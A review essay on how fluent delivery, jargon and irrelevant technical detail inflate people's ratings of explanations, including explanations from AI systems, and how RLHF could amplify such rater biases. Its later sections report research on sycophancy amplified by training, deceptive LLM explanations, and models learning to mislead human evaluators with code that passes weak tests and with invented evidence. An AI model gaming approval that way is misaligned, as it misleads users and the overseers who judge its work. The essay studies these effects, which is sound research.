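Research on lectures uses explanations and tests what people learned from them. In *Appearances Can Be Deceiving* (2013), Shana Carpenter and colleagues showed students a short video of an instructor explaining a scientific concept. In one version the instructor stood upright, kept eye contact and spoke fluidly without notes. In the other the instructor slumped, looked away and read haltingly. The content was the same. Students who saw the fluent version predicted they would remember more, but they did not recall significantly more.

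*The effect of instructor fluency on students' perceptions of instructors* (Carpenter, Mickes and colleagues, 2016) used a 22-minute lecture, which is more like a class than a minute or so of video. The same instructor gave the lecture either confidently or in an uncertain, disengaged way. Students rated the confident instructor more highly, but their test scores did not consistently differ.

Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues found that instructor fluency increased confidence in learning but did not improve learning (*Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*). Witherby and Carpenter (2022) found that the fluency of an online lecture did not affect learning but could bias students' impressions of how much they had learned and how good the instructor was. The inflated confidence is common but not universal. Carpenter, Northern and colleagues (2020)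 say it occurs "often" (*Effects of Lecture Fluency and Instructor Experience on Students' Judgments of Learning*).

Carpenter is an author of all these studies, so a replication by an independent group would add more than another by the same group. *Instructor Fluency Correlates with Students' Ratings of Their Learning and Their Instructor* examines the question in a real course. The correlation is hard to interpret because a lecturer who speaks well may also prepare well, and their students may actually learn more.

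The lecture findings are the best evidence that a smooth explanation can make people feel they understand more without improving their test performance. It is less clear that ease of processing causes this effect. A halting speaker who reads from notes is harder to follow, but also looks bored or badly prepared, and a student could reasonably expect to learn less from them. Improve with Metacognition's *Does Processing Fluency Really Matter for Metacognition in Actual Learning Situations?* makes the related point that a lecturer's fluency is not perceptual fluency. It recommends that researchers study realistic differences, such as those in lecturers' delivery, instead of contrived laboratory changes to print.

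Overconfidence would matter most if it made students stop studying too soon. In a second experiment in 2013, Carpenter's team gave students the script of the video to study for as long as they liked. Those who had watched the fluent instructor did not spend significantly less time on it.

### Hard-to-read fonts and careful thinking

If people become complacent when material is easy to process, making it harder might prompt them to think more carefully. Alter and colleagues (2007) reported four experiments supporting this idea. They made reading harder with a degraded font or awkward lettering, or made the task feel harder by having people furrow their brows. People then reasoned better about logical arguments, relied less on mental shortcuts and were less swayed by peripheral cues, which are features of a message other than its arguments. Irrelevant technical detail is arguably such a cue,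 so the effect would have given publishers an easy way to protect readers from it.

The most famous result, that people solved more counterintuitive maths problems of the bat-and-ball kind when the font was hard to read, did not replicate. Meyer, Frederick and colleagues (2015), in *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems*, pooled the original data with 16 replication attempts and found no effect on the number of problems people solved. They also looked for a benefit among people of different cognitive ability and in different formats and settings, and found none. The hard-to-read fonts did make people slightly slower.

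The replications tested maths problems, not persuasion, so they don't directly refute the finding about peripheral cues. But that finding also depends on the idea that a difficult font prompts analytic thinking, and Meyer and colleagues found little evidence that it does.

Tracy, Porot and colleagues (2023), in *Disfluency attenuates the reception of pseudoprofound and postmodernist bullshit*, report that people were less impressed by grand-sounding but meaningless text when it was hard to read. Readers may have noticed that the text was meaningless, or they may simply have rated it lower because it was unpleasant to read. If the second explanation is right, a hard-to-read font would also lower the ratings of good text and would not help readers tell good text from meaningless text.

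### How technical detail can be harder to read and still raise ratings

Some experiments have found that jargon puts people off. In *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019) gave 650 Americans three short paragraphs about self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. Each paragraph had two versions of the same length, one containing ten technical terms and the other using plain words in their place. Half the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over a term.

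Jargon lowered readers' ratings of how easy the text was to read from 5.27 to 4.57 on a seven-point scale, about 0.7 standard deviations. Providing definitions made no difference to the ratings. Bullock and colleagues conclude that jargon disrupts the experience of reading even when readers can find out what the words mean. They may be right, but one of the statements in their measure of ease was "A lot of the terms felt familiar to me", and a definition doesn't make a strange word familiar. They also did not test comprehension, so they don't know how many people looked at the definitions closely enough to benefit.

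People who found the text harder were more likely to resist its message, see the technologies as risky and oppose adopting them. The estimated effect of jargon on support through reading difficulty was only 0.08 points out of 7. This estimate also assumes that difficulty caused the resistance, but people who already disliked self-driving cars might have found a paragraph about them more tiresome to read.

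Shulman and colleagues report in *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement* that jargon also made people identify less with the science community, which in turn affected their interest in science and how well they thought they understood it. That study also had 650 participants and offered optional definitions, so it may not be independent evidence.

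The results from Bullock's readers seem to contradict those from the readers who liked explanations that mentioned charged leptons. Cruz and Lombrozo pointed out that the two kinds of study differ in how complete the text is, whether jargon is added to the text or replaces part of it, and what people rate. The table compares the main experiments on these three points.

| Study | Text | Change | Judgement | Effect |
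|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weisberg and colleagues, 2008 | Circular explanations | Added neuroscience | Satisfaction | Higher |
| Cruz and Lombrozo | Circular explanations | Added jargon | Satisfaction | Higher |
| Cruz and Lombrozo | Complete explanations | Replaced plain words with jargon | Satisfaction and comprehensibility | Both lower |
| Bullock and colleagues | Short descriptions of technologies | Replaced plain words with jargon | Felt ease | Lower |
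| Oppenheimer, first experiment | Application essays | Replaced words with longer synonyms | Whether to admit the author | Lower |

It matters which judgement people are asked to make, because a rare word makes a text harder to read, but readers may also mistake it for the answer that the explanation lacks. Bullock and colleagues asked about ease, not satisfaction, so their results don't contradict the finding that jargon can raise satisfaction.

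An explanation's completeness matters because jargon that seems to fill a gap gives readers some benefit for their extra effort. In a complete explanation, jargon only makes reading harder. Oppenheimer's long synonyms did the same in application essays, since they did not appear to add any information.

Cruz and Lombrozo's figures also suggest that satisfaction doesn't depend only on how easy an explanation is to understand. Adding jargon to complete explanations lowered comprehensibility by 0.55 points out of 7 but barely changed satisfaction. When jargon replaced plain words, comprehensibility fell by 0.83 points and satisfaction by about half as much. Readers seem to mind a difficult phrase more when it replaces the plain explanation than when it appears beside it.

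A direct test would vary ease and technical detail separately, for example by putting the same irrelevant term into simple and convoluted sentences. If both affect satisfaction, readers should find a circular explanation most satisfying when it uses the term in a simple sentence. Weisberg and colleagues found that a plain mention of "brain scans" raised ratings as much as mentions of fMRI and the parietal lobe did, which hints at this. Technical detail can be easy to read, so a writer who wants high ratings can use both cues.

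Removing jargon may have drawbacks too. Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks (2025), in *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science*, cite earlier work on an "easiness effect", in which people who read a simple account of a scientific subject overestimate how well they understand it. Plain wording may also make the author seem less expert. Readers can still learn more from a text that is easy to read, but their confidence is a poor measure of whether they have.

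## Reader reactions to explanations from AI systems

In most of the psychology experiments, readers did not know who wrote the explanation. Other researchers have tested explanations that come from an AI system or describe how one makes its decisions. They did not train any system on readers' reactions, so their results concern only how people respond. Many also measured reliance, or how often a person adopts the system's answer, whether it is right or wrong.

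### Accurate but unhelpful detail

For *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) built an untrustworthy model using records of 20,000 people who took the bar exam, the American licensing test for lawyers, in the 1990s. The model predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. It was right 93.7% of the time, but only because most candidates passed. Predicting that everyone would pass would have been right 94.8% of the time.

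After seeing a model's prediction, participants judged whether each of eight candidates would pass. One group saw only the prediction, the candidate's profile and a note that computer scientists at a prestigious university had developed the model. A second group also saw statistics on the model's accuracy. A third group saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's scores and short profiles of three similar candidates. Correll and colleagues call such additions "trust junk", an existing term for displays that raise trust but have no meaningful connection to the model or its data.

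People who saw all the information agreed with the model on 82.6% of the candidates, compared with 69.5% in the other two groups. Their satisfaction with the explanation averaged 34.2, against 26.4, and their trust in the model averaged 25.3, against 16.8 in the group with the least information. When they misjudged a candidate, they were following the model 89.3% of the time, compared with 75.3% in the other groups.

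The additions also made the model seem racially fairer. Its average rating was 3.9 out of 7 in the group with the least information and 4.8 in the other two. Ratings of gender bias, overall bias and ethics did not differ clearly between groups.

The three groups had 28, 27 and 28 people. The published statistics imply that satisfaction rose by up to 0.9 standard deviations, but with groups this small the true effect could easily be half that.

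The researchers also deliberately chose additions that flattered the model, so irrelevance was not the only thing that varied. They left out measures that would have exposed its use of race and gender. The profiles of similar candidates gave real exam results instead of the model's predictions, which helped hide that the model failed every Black man. The charts made it look as if the model considered grades and test scores, which it ignored. Unlike the frontal lobe sentence, these details pointed readers to a false conclusion. A reader who believed that the model used grades had a reason to trust it more.

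### Empty explanations

Correll's team did not test a useful explanation, so their experiment can't show whether people would have preferred one. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compares useful explanations with "placebic" ones, which look like explanations but give the reader no new information. The idea of a placebic explanation comes from Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found in 1978 that people may accept an uninformative reason for a small inconvenience.

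The 189 participants chose the age at which an imaginary person should claim Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money over a lifetime. They practised on ten cases and saw the best age after each one. A third received no explanation from the AI agent. Another third received an empty one, for example that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The rest received a useful one, for example that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later, for larger monthly payments. Everyone then took a test of ten cases without help and earned more for more accurate answers.

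| Explanations during practice | Average error in the test (years) |
|---|---|
| None | 2.87 |
| Empty | 3.05 |
| Useful | 2.52 |

People who read useful explanations did better than those who read empty ones (p = .0025). Their advantage over people who had no explanations was less certain (p = .07), although they earned significantly larger bonuses. The empty explanations did not help.

Satisfaction with the AI agent differed by only 0.04 standard deviations between empty and useful explanations. Shymanski and colleagues conclude that people found the two equally satisfying, but only one of the three statements behind this rating was about the explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. On a separate rating of how much the explanations had helped, the useful ones scored 0.30 standard deviations higher. That difference was not significant, but with 63 people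 in each group the study had only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The difference is also not far below the gap of about 0.4 between good and circular explanations in Weisberg's 2015 data. Participants may have noticed that the empty explanations were worse, even if this did not affect how much they liked the agent.

Empty explanations also did not make people more satisfied with the practice session than having no explanations did. People in this study tolerated empty explanations but did not clearly prefer them to none.

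Empty explanations may work less well when they come from a machine. Shymanski and colleagues describe a study by Bingjie Liu in which empty explanations increased trust when they seemed to come from a person, but not when they seemed to come from a machine. In another study, by Lee and others, empty explanations made human content moderators seem less biased but had no such effect for AI moderators. However, Eiband and others found that real and empty explanations increased trust in an automated recommendation system by the same amount. Findings about explanations from people may therefore not always apply to AI systems.

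### Longer answers and confidence

Longer explanations scored higher in Weisberg's 2015 experiments. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found that length similarly raised people's confidence in answers from language models. Participants read a question and the model's answer, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

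In the experiment on length, 179 people saw answers in three forms, with no explanation, a short one or a long one. The form with no explanation gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it, in a median of nine words. The short explanations had a median of 24 to 34 words, depending on the model, and the long ones 64 to 115. People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none, and most confident in those with long ones.

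Longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability as the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer as more likely to be right than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The average was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. The data were about four times as probable if length made no difference to this ability as if it did.

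The added text gave reasons for the answer, so it was not irrelevant. But most participants knew too little about the subjects to check those reasons, so a real argument may have been no more informative to them than jargon. The researchers had also picked many questions on which the models were unsure, and the models answered only 50% to 63% of them correctly. People would make fewer mistakes by trusting a more accurate model.

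The models' explanations left out useful information about how likely their answers were to be right. The probabilities that the models assigned to their answers scored about 0.75 to 0.78 on a measure of how well right answers are distinguished from wrong ones, whereas people who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6. Participants did respond sensibly when an answer began with "I am not sure". When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the answers whose wording matched the model's probability, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

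### False explanations and faulty logic

Some explanations persuade people by giving false reasons rather than no reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) had 589 people rate how true 20 statements were, on a scale from 1 to 5. An AI system then labelled each statement true or false, and participants could revise their ratings. Some people saw only the label, and others also saw an explanation by GPT-3, now a very old model. When a label was wrong, the explanation supported it.

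Even without an explanation, a wrong label raised belief in false news headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Deceptive explanations increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, respectively. These are changes in convincingness, which irrelevant neuroscience barely affects. The difference makes sense, because a made-up fact that supports a headline would, if true, be a good reason to believe the headline.

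Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. They did not preregister this comparison, and it may be biased against honest explanations. Someone who rates a true headline 4 out of 5 can move up by only one point but down by three. If initial ratings tend to be on the correct side of the scale, deceptive explanations have more room to change them.

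Readers found explanations less credible when they were logically invalid, meaning that the reasons did not support the conclusion. For example, if a false headline says a city has banned bicycles, the claim that cycling has become less popular there is an invalid reason, because it would not support the headline even if it were true. A false claim that the council voted for a ban would be a valid reason. Irrelevant detail also fails to support the conclusion, so this result is evidence against the idea that readers will accept any explanation. It fits the many experiments in which lay readers preferred good explanations to circular ones.

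However, readers who are sensitive to logic are not protected against a valid argument from invented facts. People who did better on puzzles with a tempting wrong answer were not clearly less susceptible to the deceptive explanations either.

### Diagnosing skin lesions

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a medical study of how explanations affect people when an AI system is sometimes wrong. The study appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026, according to DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026). In the first part, 623 people without medical training each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each one showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. They judged every photograph both with and without help from an AI system, which classified ten of the 12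 correctly.

One group saw only the system's prediction and confidence level. Other groups also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in people's accuracy, in percentage points, when they had the system's help.

| Help | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
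| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with a bare prediction, the written explanation raised people's accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If these effects stayed the same at other levels of AI accuracy, written explanations would improve people's overall accuracy only if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this study was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on average. However, the evidence for a difference between written explanations and bare predictions is not strong (p = .035), and people's overall accuracy did not differ clearly among the four kinds of help.

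Zewe writes in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that non-experts found vague or generic explanations more convincing. The 2025 version of the study supports the narrower claim that, when the AI was right, written explanations had a larger advantage over heat maps and similar images if dermatologists had judged the written explanations to be poor. This suggests that people were bad at judging the quality of written explanations, but doesn't mean they preferred vague ones to clear ones.

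Xu and colleagues suggest that a written explanation persuades people because it is easier to take in than a heat map. This is a processing fluency account, but they did not measure how easy the explanations were to take in. The written explanations also named reasons, such as an irregular border, that a heat map can't express. The researchers acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have made it sound confident, which could have been persuasive by itself.

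In the second part of the study, 153 primary care physicians named the disease in photographs of many different skin conditions. Wrong suggestions from the AI had almost no effect on their accuracy. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the physicians' expertise, but without help the physicians' first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. Accuracy that low could not fall much further, and a physician who replaced one wrong diagnosis with another would have seemed unaffected.

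The researchers gave the same photographs to 320 medical students to separate expertise from the difficulty of the task. The students were somewhat more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right, which the researchers counted as deference. But someone who ignores the AI and is bad at diagnosis also fits this pattern, so the result is weak evidence that physicians defer less.

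Other evidence suggests that AI systems can mislead physicians too. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions in their work, without telling them that some of the model's answers or citations would be wrong. The model's help made them more accurate but also led to false reliance.

### What performance tests can show

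Satisfaction ratings can't show whether people have learned anything, or whether they follow an AI system only when it is right. In *Beyond Satisfaction*, the test separated useful explanations from empty ones much more clearly than the ratings did. People who made smaller errors were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of −0.39 between error and satisfaction), but they had already seen their scores and may partly have been rating their own success.

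How often people rely on an AI system's predictions is not, by itself, a good measure of whether its explanations help them. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026), 320 people predicted whether a student would pass a class or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from the language model GPT-4o, and three of the four groups also saw an explanation in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style. People followed the prediction more often with a neutral explanation than with none, but were no more accurate. An unplanned analysis suggested that much of the extra reliance was on wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive explanations did not increase reliance further, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off.

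A test can miss this problem if it includes too few cases where the AI is wrong. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) examined written explanations of forecasts of a household's electricity use. An earlier study had rated such explanations highly for quality. The readers in the new experiments were AI judges, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so the results only suggest what researchers should test in people.

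In one experiment, judges estimated how large a forecast's error was. They were right 45% of the time without an explanation, 48% with the correct explanation and 46% with one written for a different week. These differences could easily be due to chance. The judges' confidence rose slightly with either explanation, although the increase with the wrong week's explanation was not quite statistically significant.

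In another experiment, the researchers corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts and asked which forecasts were reliable. The judges caught 30% of the unreliable forecasts without explanations, but only 15% with them. Explanations also raised the share of reliable forecasts they recognised from 95% to 98%, because the judges became more likely to call any forecast reliable. At these rates, explanations would raise overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 18% of forecasts were unreliable, even though the judges would miss more of the unreliable ones. Researchers therefore need to report results separately for cases where the AI is right and where it is wrong, as Xu's team did.

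Taking a test can also correct people's sense of how well they understand something. Shymanski and colleagues cite work by Chromik and others in which people overestimated how well they understood an AI system after reading limited explanations of its decisions. These participants rated their understanding lower after a test, much as Rozenblit and Keil's participants did after trying to explain how a zip works.

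A test has to measure what people are supposed to understand. Correll's participants correctly judged about two-thirds of the bar exam candidates, but that score is weak evidence that they understood the model. When the researchers asked them to describe in their own words what the model based its predictions on, three of the 83 gave a partly correct answer and none gave a fully correct one.

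## How training on human approval could reward these cues

The people in those studies reacted to finished AI systems, but developers also collect such reactions and use them to change how a system answers. If raters score an answer slightly higher when it includes an irrelevant sentence about the brain, a language model could learn to write more such sentences. The calculation behind this worry is simple, but it relies on several assumptions, some of them doubtful.

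### Comparisons, a reward model and optimisation

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually starts from a language model that can already answer questions. In the first step, raters read two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. In the second, developers train a reward model on these choices. It gives every answer a score, r, and training adjusts the scores until they predict the raters' choices as well as possible. The prediction usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that answer A beats answer B is the logistic function of the gap between their scores:

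P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean an even chance, and a gap of 1 in A's favour means that A wins 73% of the time. Conversely, if A's share of wins is known, the gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's wins to its losses.

In the third step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers also subtract a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from those of the starting model. If the penalty has strength b, the best trade-off between score and penalty is:

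new probability = old probability × exp(r / b) ÷ a constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and it cancels out when two answers are compared. Training multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by exp((r(A) − r(B)) / b), so when b is small, even a small gap in scores changes the odds a lot. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, note that rescaling every score has the same effect as changing b, so a value of b means little without the scale of the scores.

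### An illustrative calculation

Suppose that irrelevant technical detail raises ratings by g = 0.25, the average in the meta-analysis of 60 neuroscience experiments, and that ratings are independent and normally distributed. The version with the detail then wins about 57% of comparisons, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.28. Suppose also that 5% of the model's answers contain the detail before training. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds of the detail by about 17, so about 47% of answers end up containing it. With b = 0.05, training multiplies the odds by about 280, and 94% of answers end up containing it.

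The table repeats the calculation for other effects. The top and bottom rows use the ends of the meta-analysis's prediction interval, and 0.09 is its estimate for convincingness.

| Effect on ratings (g) | Comparisons won | Reward gap | Final share, b = 0.1 | Final share, b = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.22 | 44% | −0.25 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 0.09 | 53% | 0.10 | 13% | 29% |
| 0.25 | 57% | 0.28 | 47% | 94% |
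| 0.72 | 69% | 0.82 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |

All these figures are illustrative. They are based on the assumptions that the reward model learns the raters' bias exactly, that the detail is independent of everything else the raters reward, and that training reaches the optimum. Real training runs may stop well short of the optimum.

Collecting more comparisons would not remove the bias. Errors from lost concentration go in both directions and average out, but a shared preference does not. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point about raters who work under stress. In their example, which uses the same formulas, a shift in the win rate from 50% to 53% creates a reward gap of 0.12. Their numbers are also illustrative, and they present the bias as a hypothesis for others to test.

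### When optimisation amplifies a bias

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give a general version of this calculation. Their subject is a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the main theorem covers any behaviour. If a share p of answers shows the behaviour at first, training changes that share by:

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

Here M₁ is the average of exp(r / b) among answers with the behaviour, M₀ is the average among answers without it, and Z is the average over all answers. In the worked example with b = 0.1, the formula gives a rise of 42 percentage points, from 5% to 47%.

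A model that never writes irrelevant detail (p = 0) can't learn to do so this way. The exponential also gives the highest scores great weight when b is small, so technical detail could spread even if it lowers the average score, as long as a few answers containing it score extremely well. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise traces over-optimisation, in which a model earns high scores with poor answers, to reward errors among the highest-scoring answers.

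Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. They then tried best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. As N grew, agreement became more common on questions where agreeing answers had the higher average score and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

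A tiny bias in a reward model can also decide the outcome of best-of-N selection. Suppose a model writes ten equally good answers, each with a 5% chance of containing irrelevant detail. If the reward model scores the detail even slightly higher, an answer containing it will be selected whenever there is one, which is about 40% of the time. With 64 answers, this rises to 96%. The size of the reward gap doesn't matter here because the answers are otherwise equal. When answers differ in quality, those differences will often outweigh a gap of 0.28.

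Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, describe a similar tiebreaker based partly on processing fluency. They propose that raters favour typical text because it is familiar and easy to process, and they measure typicality by the text's probability under a language model that has not been through RLHF. In 6,874 pairs of answers with equal ratings for correctness, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. In their theory, this bias raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to the power 1 + a/b, where a is the weight raters give to typicality and b is the strength of the training penalty for moving away from the starting model. If a equals b, an answer that was three times as probable as its rival becomes nine times as probable.

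Even among equally correct answers, the more typical ones may have been clearer or more complete. Technical prose may also be predictable to a language model but difficult for a lay reader. The data are stronger evidence that people prefer typical text than that they prefer it because it is easy to read.

The worked example's assumption of independence is probably false. People who know a subject tend to use its vocabulary, so raters who reward knowledge may also reward the vocabulary. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) shows that a trait can spread with no reward of its own. The paper derives the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. Under this equation, the average level of a trait changes in each training step by the covariance between the trait and the factor by which training multiplies each answer's probability. In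 a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, the reward depended only on quality, but traits became more common if they correlated positively with quality and rarer if they correlated negatively. Irrelevant detail could therefore spread faster or more slowly than in the worked example, depending on what tends to appear alongside it.

### Whether raters would prefer the detail

Raters in RLHF compare two answers, whereas participants in most of the psychology experiments rated explanations one at a time. The worked example treats the two ratings as independent, but one person's ratings of two answers usually correlate, so the same average preference produces a higher win rate. With a correlation of 0.5, an effect of g = 0.25 gives a win rate of 60% instead of 57%, and a final share of 74% at b = 0.1. Neuroscience did sway side-by-side choices in Weisberg's direct-choice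 experiment, but the effect was clear only among undergraduates. Paid raters are probably more like the online workers.

The instructions to raters also matter, because a rater who has to pick the more helpful answer is probably judging something close to satisfaction, and neuroscience has a larger effect on satisfaction than on convincingness. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) warns that raters under time pressure may rely on superficial features. It recommends asking about specific qualities separately, or at least telling raters how to weigh them, for example by putting accuracy before fluency. That advice would help less with the frontal lobe sentence, because the sentence may be accurate.

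Experts could cancel the bias if they mark down irrelevant detail. If one rater in five is an expert, and experts prefer the plain version as strongly as the others prefer the detailed one, the detailed version's overall win rate falls from 57% to 54%, and the final share at b = 0.1 falls from 47% to 22%. With preferences of equal strength, the bias disappears only when half the raters are experts. They would also need to be experts in the subject of each answer they rate, because scientists from other fields are still susceptible.

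A few emphatic rejections of the detailed version can outweigh many mild preferences for it. Shapira and colleagues show that the average reward gap depends on the average log-odds across pairs of answers, and log-odds are far from zero when nearly everyone agrees. If the detailed version wins 57% of comparisons on nine topics out of ten but only 2% on the tenth, where the irrelevance is obvious, it still wins slightly more than half of all comparisons, but its average reward gap is −0.14.

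Wide variation between experiments makes the size of the effect hard to predict, but training could still increase use of the detail, because a language model can learn to use a cue on just the topics where it works. If the detail has a reward gap of +0.28 on half of all topics and −0.28 on the other half, its average effect on the reward is zero. But at b = 0.1, the share of answers containing it rises to 47% on the first half and falls to 0.3% on the second, which raises the overall share from 5% to about 24%. This requires both the reward model and the language model to distinguish the two kinds of topic.

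### Whether the reward model would learn the preference

With about 400 pairs of answers that differed only in the technical detail, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a 57% win rate. Preference data often contain many more pairs, but the answers in each pair differ in many ways. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) points out that cues in training data often appear together with other uncontrolled factors. A reward model could therefore learn to reward length when technical detail caused the wins, or the reverse.

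Shapira and colleagues prove that a bias in raters' choices carries over even to an imperfect reward model if the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors. In the worked example, the reward model is guaranteed to favour the irrelevant detail if its average error is below about 6 percentage points and all the relevant win rates lie between 30% and 70%.

### Why detail may be easier to learn than a good explanation

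A model can mention the frontal lobe without knowing why people overestimate what others know. A good explanation requires that knowledge, so the model may rarely write one. The starting probabilities in the formula reflect this difference.

In Weisberg's 2015 data, good explanations scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher than circular ones, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.45. If 5% of a model's answers contained good explanations at first, training with b = 0.1 would raise that share to 83%, well above the share with irrelevant detail. If the share started at 0.1%, the same training would raise it to about 8%.

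In practice, rare good explanations are at a further disadvantage because training can reinforce only the answers the model writes. Soubki's team sampled eight answers to each question. With eight samples, the chance of getting at least one answer of a given kind is 34% if that kind makes up 5% of the model's answers, but only 0.8% if it makes up 0.1%.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models, now several years old, to answer questions about long passages and to write computer programs. Human approval of the models' output rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but correctness barely changed. In the programming task, the researchers rewarded the models for passing the two simplest tests of each program, because the human evaluators also tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The models learned to write partly incorrect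 programs that passed all the evaluators' tests.

The evaluators had only three minutes for each question and ten for each program, so with more time they might have approved fewer wrong answers. Some of the tactics the models learned, such as inventing evidence, also relied on false information rather than irrelevant detail. The study supports the general claim that winning approval can be easier than improving quality, but it doesn't show that models learn to add technical detail.

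*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) divides the reward into a true part and a spurious part, and gives a simple example in which RLHF reduces the share of acceptable answers even though the reward had looked predictive in training.

### When the model has no good explanation

Jargon helped only circular explanations in Cruz and Lombrozo's experiments, which limits the argument that training on human approval could reward it. A model that can explain the mechanism would gain little from adding jargon and would do better to state the mechanism plainly.

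The incentive to add jargon is therefore strongest when the model has no good explanation. The spread of the ratings implies that added jargon raised satisfaction with circular explanations by nearly 0.4 standard deviations. With the worked example's starting share and b = 0.1, jargon would eventually appear in about 80% of circular answers but remain rare in complete ones.

Jargon also does the most harm in these answers, because it hides the gaps that could show readers that the model doesn't know the cause. The experiments did not include an admission of ignorance, so they can't show whether raters would prefer one to a circular answer with jargon.

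Irrelevant neuroscience may tempt a model more widely, because it also raised ratings of good explanations in Fernandez-Duque's experiments.

### Penalties for known cues

Developers can subtract points for a cue they know about. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest penalty that stops training from making a behaviour more common. In the worked example, this penalty equals the reward gap of 0.28. Applying it requires a way to detect the cue. A program can easily spot technical terms, but to detect *irrelevant* detail it has to judge whether the terms contribute to the explanation, which lay readers find hard.

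A penalty on length is simpler and would discourage added sentences, but not jargon that replaces plain words. When Lamparth's team penalised length while training a small language model, its answers became shorter, but also overconfident and less accurate on open-ended trivia questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The team also surveyed 30 published works on reducing such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show that a bias had disappeared rather than moved to another feature.

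Other parts of the reward may suppress a cue without targeting it. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal. The updated model was excessively supportive, and OpenAI withdrew it. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". A cue that seems harmless under one mixture of rewards could become more common when developers change the mixture.

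### Who or what supplies the approval

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk report that paid raters, the traditional source of preference data, often work as contractors for outside vendors. Preference data also comes from users. OpenAI tries promising models on a small number of users and looks at their ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. The French government collects similar choices from the public through the website compar:IA. The paper *compar:IA* (2026) warns that an answer's style can bias these choices, and that this bias is hard to separate from what users actually prefer. Someone who asks a chatbot to explain an unfamiliar subject is in much the same position as the lay participants in the psychology experiments.

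AI judges now also supply some of the approval. In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, a language model scores answers against several written criteria, which the researchers derived from about 100,000 scientific and technical documents. A criterion that requires a specific mechanism could expose a circular explanation, unless the judge accepts the name of a brain region as a mechanism. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that AI judges are biased towards text they can easily predict, which could include technical prose that people find hard to read.

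A program can check a sum or test a piece of code without depending on anyone's taste. But Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* that many tasks combining images and language are only partly checkable. Whether a sentence explains anything is even harder to check automatically.

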